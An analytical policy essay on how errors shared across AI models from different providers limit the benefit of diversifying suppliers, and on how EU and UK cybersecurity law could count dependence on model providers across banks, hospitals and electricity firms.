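A switching test cannot reveal an unnoticed mistake that a bank's usual model and its fallback both make. If models from different providers share mistakes, a regulator that persuades banks to spread their work over several providers could make the market less concentrated without removing much of the risk of a common error.

Suppose every bank in a country screens payments with one model, which misses 5% of the sanctioned names it sees. Payments involving those names go through at every bank. Half the banks then switch to another provider's model that also misses 5%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index falls from 10,000 to 5,000, so the market might no longer meet a threshold based on concentration. How much safer the banks are depends on which names the second model misses.

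### The arithmetic of joint errors

If two models each err on a share *p* of cases, the share on which both err is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. With unrelated errors, both models miss 0.05², or 0.25%, of the names. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss:

0.0025 + (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.02625, or about 2.6%

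Moving half the banks therefore cuts the share of names that pass everywhere from 5% to 2.6%, rather than to 0.25%. The concentration index is 5,000 in both cases.

Models rarely have identical error rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The share of names that both models miss can never exceed the lower of their two error rates. The formula also shows why a bank shouldn't choose a second model only because it is different. If a less similar rival erred on 15% of names, with a correlation of 0.3, both models would miss 3.1% of names, compared with 2.6% for the more similar but more accurate rival.

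The same arithmetic applies to faults that affect a whole model for a period. In the example based on the work of Nagaraj and Lee, splitting AI agents between two models that fail independently lowers average harm in the worst 5% of periods from 0.75 to 0.66. If the models' failures have a correlation of 0.5, the average stays at 0.75, because at least one model then fails in only 4.5% of periods, all of which fall within the worst 5%.

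### How a better algorithm can produce worse results

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. A fault in that algorithm could affect them all, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without such a fault.

In their model, two firms choose in random order from the same pool of candidates, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that both firms can use. Under two conditions on how the rankings behave, there is always some such algorithm that each firm would rationally choose whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people in total if both used their own evaluators.

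An invented example shows how this happens. Three candidates are worth 10, 4 and 0 to a firm. Each firm's evaluator ranks them correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order otherwise. The shared algorithm ranks them correctly 82.5% of the time and in reverse order otherwise.

- If both firms use the algorithm, the first hire is worth 8.25 on average. The second firm always gets the middle candidate, worth 4, because it uses the same list. The total is 12.25.
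- If both use their own evaluators, the first hire is worth 8 on average. The second is worth 4.32, because when the first firm wrongly hires the worst candidate, the second usually hires the best one. The total is 12.32.

Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival chooses. What the pair loses is the second opinion.

The loss in this example is under 1%, and the theorem does not establish how large it would be in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The mechanism also requires firms to compete for the same people. It could apply to lenders choosing among borrowers, but not to banks screening payments for sanctions violations, because banks do not compete over which payments to stop.

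Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, focus more on the people the algorithms judge. They measure how often a person fails everywhere, such as being rejected by every employer, and divide this by the rate expected if the decisions were independent. In the screening example, the ratio is 2.625% divided by 0.25%, or 10.5.

This ratio would be a poor basis for a designation threshold because it tends to rise as models improve. Two models that always err together have a ratio of 20 if they err on 5% of cases and 100 if they err on 1%, although the second pair does less harm.

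In their experiments, systems trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, depending on how developers adapted it. Failures were more uniform when developers trained only a small final component than when they adjusted the whole model. Two vendors that build on one provider's model may therefore share more or fewer of its errors, depending on how much each changes it.

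### What the first large experiments found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

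These percentages show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They should not be used as ρ in the formula for joint errors, because ρ depends on how often both models are wrong. In a yes-or-no task such as matching names, being wrong together and giving the same wrong answer are the same thing, because there is only one wrong answer to give.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair adds to the agreement rate, with the others held constant.

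| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face questions | HELM questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 percentage points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

All three characteristics predict shared errors. On HELM, which includes many commercial models, accuracy matters about six times as much as having the same developer. In a third experiment, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. More accurate models again had more similar errors, but the effect of having the same developer was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

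Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They take the agreement between two models, subtract the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracy, and divide by the most that could have remained. Two models that each err on 5% of yes-or-no cases would agree on 90.5% by chance. If they both err on 2.625%, they agree on 95.25%, and the score is:

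(95.25 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5) = 0.5

In this simple case, the score equals ρ. For multiple-choice questions, the measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models tend to choose and how confident they are.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Hard questions explained little of the rise, but the researchers could not establish its cause. If the trend continues, switching from one leading model to another will give a bank less protection from shared errors as both models improve.

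### How large the correlation is in newer models

Later experiments report correlations that can go into the formula. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On mixed general questions, errors correlated at 0.53 within a developer's family of models and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. If the first pair of figures held for models that each miss 5% of names, choosing a second model from another family instead of the same one would cut the share of names that both miss from 2.8% to 2.4%.

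Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference when they tested 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims by reading the models' internal activity. With one reading method, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The accuracy of the individual models mattered at least as much as their origin.

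Numerical estimates show a clearer benefit from changing models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models.

The highest error correlation between commercial rivals comes from a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the answers to 568 questions about real events, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

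By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. This suggests that some pairs of leading models may be much more independent than the averages imply. But the comparison used just 62 tasks, so the true correlation for this pair could plausibly be as high as 0.36.

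The assumed correlation of 0.5 in the screening example is therefore within the range that researchers have found. None of these experiments measured sanctions screening, and a regulator would need a separate estimate for each critical function.

### Why pairs are not enough

A regulator concerned with the whole market needs to know how often every provider's model fails on the same case. Chen shows that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine this when there are three or more models. Suppose three models each err half the time, and no pair has correlated errors. If either zero or two models err on every case, the three never all fail together, but if either one or three err on every case, they all fail together 25% of the time.

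Adding providers also stops helping once the remaining errors are cases that every model misses. Suppose all models miss the same 2% of sanctioned names, and each independently misses about 3% of the rest. With two providers, both would miss the same 2.1% of names, and with ten, all would miss the same 2.0%. Adding the tenth provider would reduce market concentration but barely change the share of names that all providers miss.

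Chen found such cases in an expanded test of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. In a smaller test, all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63 programming problems. For each multiple-choice science question, at least one model answered correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of those questions, all the models tested failed on the same 10. A panel of language models graded those answers, so shared mistakes among the graders could have affected the count.

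It would be wrong to conclude that tasks with fixed options are safe. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

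9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

In a majority vote, these nine models would be worth little more than two independent ones, even though a market divided equally among them would look very diverse, with a concentration index of about 1,111.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a bank with no answer key would not know which models were right.

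### A test of what the shared model adds

Two systems can fail on the same cases for reasons unrelated to their models. A test question may be ambiguous, or its official answer may be wrong. In sanctions screening, two banks may use the same incomplete list. A regulator that blamed all shared errors on the models would overestimate how much changing providers could reduce them.

*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) proposes a test that would separate these causes. If insurers used the same model to assess buildings from images, it might misjudge a type of construction across all their portfolios. But insurers with similar houses in the path of the same storm would make similar errors even if they used different models. The test would keep the insured properties, storm scenarios, insurers' data and later calculations the same, and change only whether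 the insurers share a model or use separately trained ones. Any change in the correlation of their errors would then come from sharing the model.

Blier-Wong has not run the test. Researchers would repeat the comparison after each insurer had fine-tuned the model on its own claims, to see how much of the shared error remained. They would then calculate how the remaining error changed the money each insurer set aside for claims or the cover it offered.

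A financial regulator could adapt it to payment screening by giving two banks the same known cases, sanctions lists, instructions and cut-offs. If each system missed 5% of names, the results might look like this.

| Models the two banks use | Invented correlation | Names that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| One provider's model | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| Models from two providers | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Two models trained separately on different data | 0.3 | 1.7% |

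Moving to a second provider would remove 1.9 percentage points of common error, and greater independence between the models could remove another 0.9 points. The remaining 1.7 points would persist even with separately trained models, so to reduce them the regulator would do better to look for faults in the lists or the instructions.

Training large models only for this test would be very expensive, so a regulator could use small ones or compare the language models with older matching software. The older software makes more errors overall, but it may catch some names that every language model misses.

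### The case for a common model

Some researchers, including Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 theorem, think critics exaggerate the danger of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. They accept that using different algorithms can bring more information to a decision, but argue that a single system combining several algorithms could keep much of that advantage, if such a system proves practical.

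The argument about jobs depends on a fixed number of openings. It may hold roughly for lenders with a fixed amount to lend, but it doesn't apply to banks screening payments for sanctions violations, because they have no set number of payments to stop.

Experiments with language models support part of the defence. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by its model. When 20 employers used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. But some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In a related simulation with a fixed number of jobs, the applicants who were hired got jobs with employers they liked better when all employers used the same model. Employers did best with the latest models, even though those models' errors were more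 correlated than the errors of randomly chosen models.

Using different models can also increase some kinds of harm. A sanctioned company that can take its business to any bank needs only one that will let its payments through. If all banks use a single model that misses 5% of sanctioned names, 5% get through. With two models, each missing 5%, the share that gets through at least one group of banks rises to 7.4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 9.75% if their errors are independent. However, a second model gives a wrongly flagged customer another chance of being accepted. A regulator therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about errors that all banks make or errors that at least one bank makes.

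Shared errors on a benchmark also may not lead to shared losses. Blier-Wong notes that insurers with different properties and calculations may suffer different consequences from the same mistake. People may also ignore a model's advice. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved towards the models' predictions after ChatGPT's release, and found no clear effect after accounting for the forecasters' own progress towards the right answer. This result is only weak reassurance, because the study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the models, so they have less reason to copy the models' predictions.

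The strongest practical advantage of a common model is that its provider can correct a fault once for everyone. If a dozen separate models had the same fault, each developer would have to find and fix it. Blier-Wong adds that a correction can also cause trouble, because several insurers might raise their estimates of flood risk and withdraw cover from the same area at once.

A provider can correct only the faults that someone finds, and correlated errors are harder to find. If a supervisor ran the same payments through two models and investigated every disagreement, it would find 95% of the first model's misses if the models' errors were independent, but only 47.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

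Gorbett and colleagues detect some of the remaining shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models a statement and its opposite. In screening, these might be "these two names belong to the same person" and "these two names belong to different people." If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method misses consistent errors, such as when both models reject the true statement and accept the false one.

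Known faults could provide better evidence. When a provider corrects a fault that let sanctioned names through, a supervisor could ask banks with rival models to run the same names through them. The rival models would miss about 5% of the names if their errors were unrelated to the first model's, and more than half if the correlation were 0.5.

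## Who could count dependence across critical sectors

Hospitals, electricity firms and public bodies can buy the same AI models as banks, but they answer to different regulators. Suppose one model provider supports critical functions at 8% of a country's banks, 9% of its hospitals and 7% of its electricity firms. If each regulator borrowed the 10% cut-off from DORA's numerical screen, none would examine the provider further. In a country with 200 banks, 300 hospitals and 100 electricity firms, a failure would still disrupt 16 banks, 27 hospitals and 7 electricity firms at once.

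Pooling the figures does not solve the problem. The 50 affected organisations make up 8.3% of the 600, and a pooled share can never exceed the highest share in any one sector. Adding the three percentages gives 24%, but this total is meaningless because each percentage is a share of a different sector.

A failure that hits banks, hospitals and electricity firms at once is worse than three separate failures because the sectors compete for the same fallbacks. Suppose rival providers can take on 20,000 extra requests an hour, and the banks need 12,000, the hospitals 10,000 and the electricity firms 5,000. Each regulator would find that its own sector could switch, but together the sectors need 27,000. They also depend on one another. A hospital can work on paper for longer if the power stays on and its suppliers get paid.

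A cross-sector rule therefore needs to consider how many sectors would be disrupted at the same time. It might open a review when a provider reaches 10% in one sector or 5% in each of three. The provider in the example would meet the second condition. These cut-offs are invented for illustration, and someone would still have to collect the figures to apply the rule.

### The two EU directives

The EU's main cybersecurity law outside finance is Directive 2022/2555, known as NIS2, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024. It covers 18 sectors, including energy, health and public administration. In general it applies to organisations with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. A smaller organisation is also covered if, for example, it is a country's only provider of an essential service or its failure could create a significant systemic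 risk. But this exception applies only to the types of organisation that NIS2 lists, which do not include developers of AI models.

A model provider could still be covered because of how it delivers its model. NIS2 lists cloud computing services, which give customers remote access on demand to a shared pool of computing resources. A hosted model that customers reach through an API fits that description fairly well, although a provider might argue that it sells answers rather than computing power. NIS2 also lists managed service providers, which help run their customers' IT systems. A provider whose AI agent maintained a hospital's network might qualify, but one whose model summarised patients' notes would not. *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes NIS2 among the laws that can apply to AI agents, depending on what the agent does, where it operates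 and who uses it.

Coverage under NIS2 would not produce a count of dependence. Organisations under the directive must manage risks from their direct suppliers and report significant incidents, but they don't have to record which critical functions rely on which model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, keeps a registry of cloud and managed service providers that lists their contact details and the countries they serve, but not their customers. NIS2 allows member states to assess the security of a critical supply chain jointly with the Commission and ENISA. They could choose to assess AI models, but they would first have to gather data on who uses each model.

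Directive 2022/2557, on the resilience of critical entities, comes closer to the right test because its criteria cover dependence in every sector it lists, while DORA's cover dependence among financial firms. The directive gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations whose failure would significantly disrupt an essential service. Authorities must consider the number of users, other sectors' dependence on the service, the severity and duration of the harm, market share, the area affected and the alternatives. The directive sets no numerical cut-off of its own.

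Few model providers are likely to meet the other conditions. The directive's list includes cloud services and data centres but not AI models. A critical entity must also have infrastructure in the country that identifies it, which would exclude a provider whose computers were all abroad. DORA and NIS2 already apply to critical entities in banking and digital infrastructure, so the directive exempts those entities from most of its duties. A shared model is more likely to appear in a country's risk assessment than on its list of critical entities. The assessment must examine how sectors depend on one another.

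### The UK Bill and its critical suppliers

The UK's own reform, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, was still before Parliament in early December 2026. Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, calls it the most significant change to UK cybersecurity legislation in nearly a decade. The government introduced the Bill in November 2025. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). In *NCSC insights into what the CSRB means for the UK's critical suppliers*, the law firm Slaughter and May expected the Bill to become law in early 2027, with compliance deadlines probably in 2028.

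The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) extends cybersecurity regulations that date from 2018, the NIS Regulations, to data centres and managed service providers. It also lets regulators designate critical suppliers. The UK government's *Designating critical suppliers*, a policy paper last updated in March 2026, sets out four conditions:

- the supplier provides goods or services directly to an organisation that the same regulator oversees;
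- it relies on network and information systems to do so;
- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt essential, digital or managed services;
- the disruption would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in at least part of the UK.

The regulator must also consider whether customers could realistically get the service elsewhere and whether other rules could deal with the risk. There is no numerical threshold, and a small supplier can qualify.

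The third condition is broad enough to cover the three-sector example. It applies to disruption at any of the supplier's customers that provide essential services "of a particular kind or generally", so an energy regulator could apparently take hospitals into account. However, the regulator would have no data about hospitals and no obligation to ask for any. In the government's illustration, a company serves both water and energy operators, and the two regulators consult each other only after each has independently found that the company meets the test. If each had found a share of 7% or 9% unremarkable, they would not have consulted.

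Banks add a further difficulty because the NIS Regulations don't cover them. A health or energy regulator might decide not to designate the provider because the Treasury could do so under financial law, while the Treasury might decide that 8% of banks was too few to threaten the financial system.

The condition on direct supply means the Bill covers only some indirect dependence. The Information Commission regulates large managed service providers, so it could designate a model provider that sells to one serving hospitals, but no regulator could do so if the model reached those hospitals only through an unregulated vendor's software. In August 2026, two members of the House of Lords, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones, proposed to close this gap. Their text, in the UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, would cover suppliers on which an essential service materially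 depends, whether they supply it directly or "through one or more intermediaries".

Members of the Lords also asked whether AI models counted as digital services. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones that would add "an AI product or service" to the definition. According to its explanatory note, the amendment is meant to probe whether the Bill already covers generative models. Without such wording, whether a model counts depends on what the company supplies.

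| What the company supplies | NIS2 | Critical entities directive | UK Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model, through an API | Arguably covered as a cloud service | Only as a cloud service with infrastructure in the country, and then exempt from most duties | Arguably covered as a cloud service; otherwise a regulator could designate the company as a critical supplier |
| An agent that runs customers' IT systems | Possibly covered as a managed service | Not covered for this work alone | Possibly covered as a managed service; otherwise a regulator could designate the company as a critical supplier |
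| Model weights to download | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The duties on a designated model provider might not cover every risk. The Bill deals with incidents that affect the operation or security of computer systems, such as an outage or an attack. It less clearly covers a provider's decision to retire a model, or an update that changes the model's answers without interrupting the service. The government will set the duties later and has said they will be no stricter than those on the operators that designated suppliers serve.

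In October the government added a proposal about AI itself. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment meant to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the amendment much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Even if Smith is right, inspectors would learn about a company's models but not necessarily which hospitals could not work without them.

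Parliament's wider debate on AI safety has paid little attention to this problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identifies ten gaps in UK regulation, including no statutory powers for access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous activity. None of the ten headings concerns essential services that share a model.

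### Two rejected or contested ways to draw the line

In February, MPs debated an amendment to the Bill that would have dealt with concentration directly. It would have barred a managed service provider from serving so many customers in one sector that an incident would cause significant national disruption. A provider already above that "critical risk threshold" would have had to shed customers. The shadow minister objected that this would restrict customers' choice and their access to scarce cybersecurity expertise, according to the official record, Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026). The committee did not adopt the amendment, which could also have missed the provider in the three-sector example because it counted customers within one sector.

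In the House of Lords, Lord Ravensdale proposed a cross-sector test for suppliers. Regulators would have had to consider how many essential services relied on a supplier, how easily it could be replaced, whether an incident could spread through several sectors, and whether customers could manage the risk through their own contracts. The government would have published common criteria for all 12 sectoral regulators.

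Common criteria would make the regulators' figures easier to combine. But according to the explanatory note, the amendment would reserve designation for suppliers that pose multi-sectoral or macroeconomic risks, which might exclude a supplier that could do grave harm in one sector. The government's main example of a critical supplier is Synnovis, which analyses blood samples for the National Health Service. A cyberattack on it in June 2024 disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations at London hospitals. A cross-sector test for designation should therefore supplement the tests within each sector, not replace them.

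### What the figures outside finance measure

The Synnovis attack shows what the loss of one supplier can do to hospitals, but Synnovis did not supply an AI model. The 11,000 disrupted appointments and operations measure harm after a failure, so a regulator can't use them to work out how many other hospitals would have stopped if a different supplier had failed.

The shadow minister told MPs that three large US technology companies receive at least 70% of public sector spending on cloud services. Like a market share in finance, this figure doesn't show which services would stop if a supplier failed.

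Size is also an uncertain guide to importance. The science minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the Bill would cover only about 11% of managed service providers but 97.6% of the market's revenue. The remaining providers could still include a small company that maintains one essential system at every ambulance service, which is why the government also wants to be able to designate small suppliers.

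The energy sector has a very similar problem with industrial control devices. One MP told the committee that power stations, railways and water companies often use the same devices, bought through integrators and distributors. The manufacturer may not know where its devices end up. If one operator finds a fault, operators using the same equipment in other sectors may not hear about it. An AI model provider that sells through vendors and cloud platforms would know just as little about its final users.

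None of these figures measures how many hospitals, departments or electricity firms would lose a critical function if a particular model provider failed. Counting the organisations that use AI would not measure this either, for the same reasons as in finance.

### Three designs for a common count

Governments could collect the figures in three ways. A common register would require every bank, hospital and electricity firm to report its critical functions, and the models those functions depend on, to one authority. A provider duty would require each model provider to report its critical customers. Pooled sector counts would let each regulator keep its own records and send a central body only the totals for each provider.

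Of the 50 organisations in the example, 12 might buy the model directly from the provider, and the other 38 might use it through the products of three software vendors.

| Design | What the authority receives | How it handles the 38 indirect users | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common register | Entries from all 600 organisations, including their fallbacks | Most would name a vendor, not the model | Which hospitals, banks and electricity firms have no fallback |
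| Provider duty | One report from each provider | The provider could name the three vendors but perhaps not their customers | Each provider's important direct customers |
| Pooled sector counts | Three totals for each provider | Each regulator must find out which model every product uses | Which providers matter most, but not who depends on them |

The common register would give the fullest answer, because only the hospital knows whether its staff could do the work by hand. It would also be the most dangerous if it leaked. An attacker could use it to find the provider whose failure would stop the most hospitals, or the hospitals least able to cope. Access controls would reduce that risk, but 600 organisations would update the register and several regulators would consult it, so an attacker would have many possible ways to gain access.

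A duty on providers would require far fewer reports, and providers could update them quickly. The UK Bill may require part of this work anyway. Under it, cloud companies and other regulated digital services that suffer a significant incident would have to identify and notify the customers it had probably harmed. If a hosted model counts as a cloud service, its provider would have to be able to list those customers, though only after such an incident.

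This design has a weakness, which is that providers don't know how their customers use the model. An account in a hospital's name might support the emergency department or the newsletter. The provider would have to ask, and the hospital might not want to answer, since a supplier that knows its customer has no alternative can charge more. Reed and colleagues point out that commercial confidentiality already keeps companies in the AI supply chain from passing on what they know about risks. A duty to report to a regulator could overcome this only if the regulator kept the answers from the other companies in the chain.

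Pooled counts protect confidentiality best. The health regulator might report that 27 hospitals, or 9%, depend on the provider and that 19 of them have no tested fallback, without naming any hospital. The central body would then see three moderate shares side by side. For this to work, regulators would have to report every provider above a low floor, perhaps 1%, even if it fell below the regulator's own threshold. They would also have to define dependence the same way and use the same name for each provider.

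Totals can hide a very important customer. If the only electricity firm that relied on a model ran the national grid, the energy regulator would report dependence of 1%. The regulator would have to flag such a customer separately, but a flag next to a count of one would nearly identify the firm.

The pooled design is the best place to start, with one addition to capture indirect dependence. Each software vendor that serves critical sectors would tell the central body which models its products run on. For example, the health regulator would know that 22 hospitals use a certain product to read scans, and the central body would tell it whose model that product runs on. Linking a hospital to a model would require both sets of records, so someone who stole the vendors' file would learn which products share a model but not which hospitals use them.

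The central body would still need the power to ask for the names of organisations using a provider when the totals were worrying. If it found 8%, 9% and 7% for one provider, it might need to know whether the hospitals and electricity firms were in the same city. It could request names for that provider alone and delete them after the review.

### Weighing a hospital against a bank

A central body that wanted a single figure would have to decide how to weight banks against hospitals. Even a simple count of the people affected could leave hospitals with almost no effect on the total. If the provider's failure delayed payments for 1.6 million bank customers and cancelled 3,000 hospital appointments, the patients would make up less than 0.2% of the people counted. The two sectors would count equally only if the body counted one cancelled appointment as about 530 delayed payments.

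Money is no better as a common measure across sectors. Synnovis put its losses from the 2024 attack at £32.7 million, which would be a minor loss for a large bank. But the shadow minister told MPs that the attack had caused serious harm to at least two patients, and linked one death to the long wait for blood test results.

MPs had the same difficulty when they debated what makes a supplier critical. The shadow minister argued that a hospital would stop without its cleaners, porters or patient transport, so a test of significant impact would exclude almost no suppliers. Another MP suggested that the difference might be how quickly the loss of a service would matter.

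The central body could compare sectors by how long each could go without the provider before serious harm began, which would avoid having to weigh harm to patients against disrupted payments. Each regulator would estimate this time for its own sector, using its own definition of serious harm. The estimates might be four hours for the hospitals, eight for the electricity firms and 24 for the banks. An outage of about five hours, the average for OpenAI in Wu's registry, would then cause serious harm only in the hospitals, while a two-day outage would cause it in all three sectors. The central body could base its rule on the number of sectors that would suffer serious harm after a given time.

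This method is also partly arbitrary, because someone must decide what counts as a sector. If the government listed gas and electricity separately, a provider that served energy companies would be more likely to reach three sectors than one that served only hospitals. Regulators might exaggerate how fragile their sectors are to get attention, so the central body should check their estimates against real outages.

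### Where the count could sit

In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre would be well suited to counting dependence across sectors. Under the Bill it would receive incident notifications from every sector that the NIS Regulations cover, so it could compare its counts with the effects of real failures. It would need the figures for banks from the financial regulators. Companies might be more willing to share information with it because it doesn't regulate them, but it would have to pass its findings to an authority that could designate the provider.

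The government plans to consult on how to support coordination when a supplier works across several sectors. Lord Arbuthnot's amendments would require the Bill's periodic review to cover dependence on third parties, including risks from companies outside the regulations, and to take place every two years instead of every five. This review would be a useful check on the whole system, but the count of dependence across sectors would need updating far more often.

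In the EU, the Commission is already an observer on DORA's Oversight Forum and takes part in joint supply-chain assessments under NIS2. It could ask both groups for totals by provider, but member states' authorities would first have to collect the figures for hospitals and electricity firms.

The largest model providers sell in many countries, so national counts could miss a shared dependence, just as sectoral counts do. According to Telecompaper, the UK government's October proposals would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. The UK could still compare totals with the EU and the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, without naming individual organisations such as hospitals.
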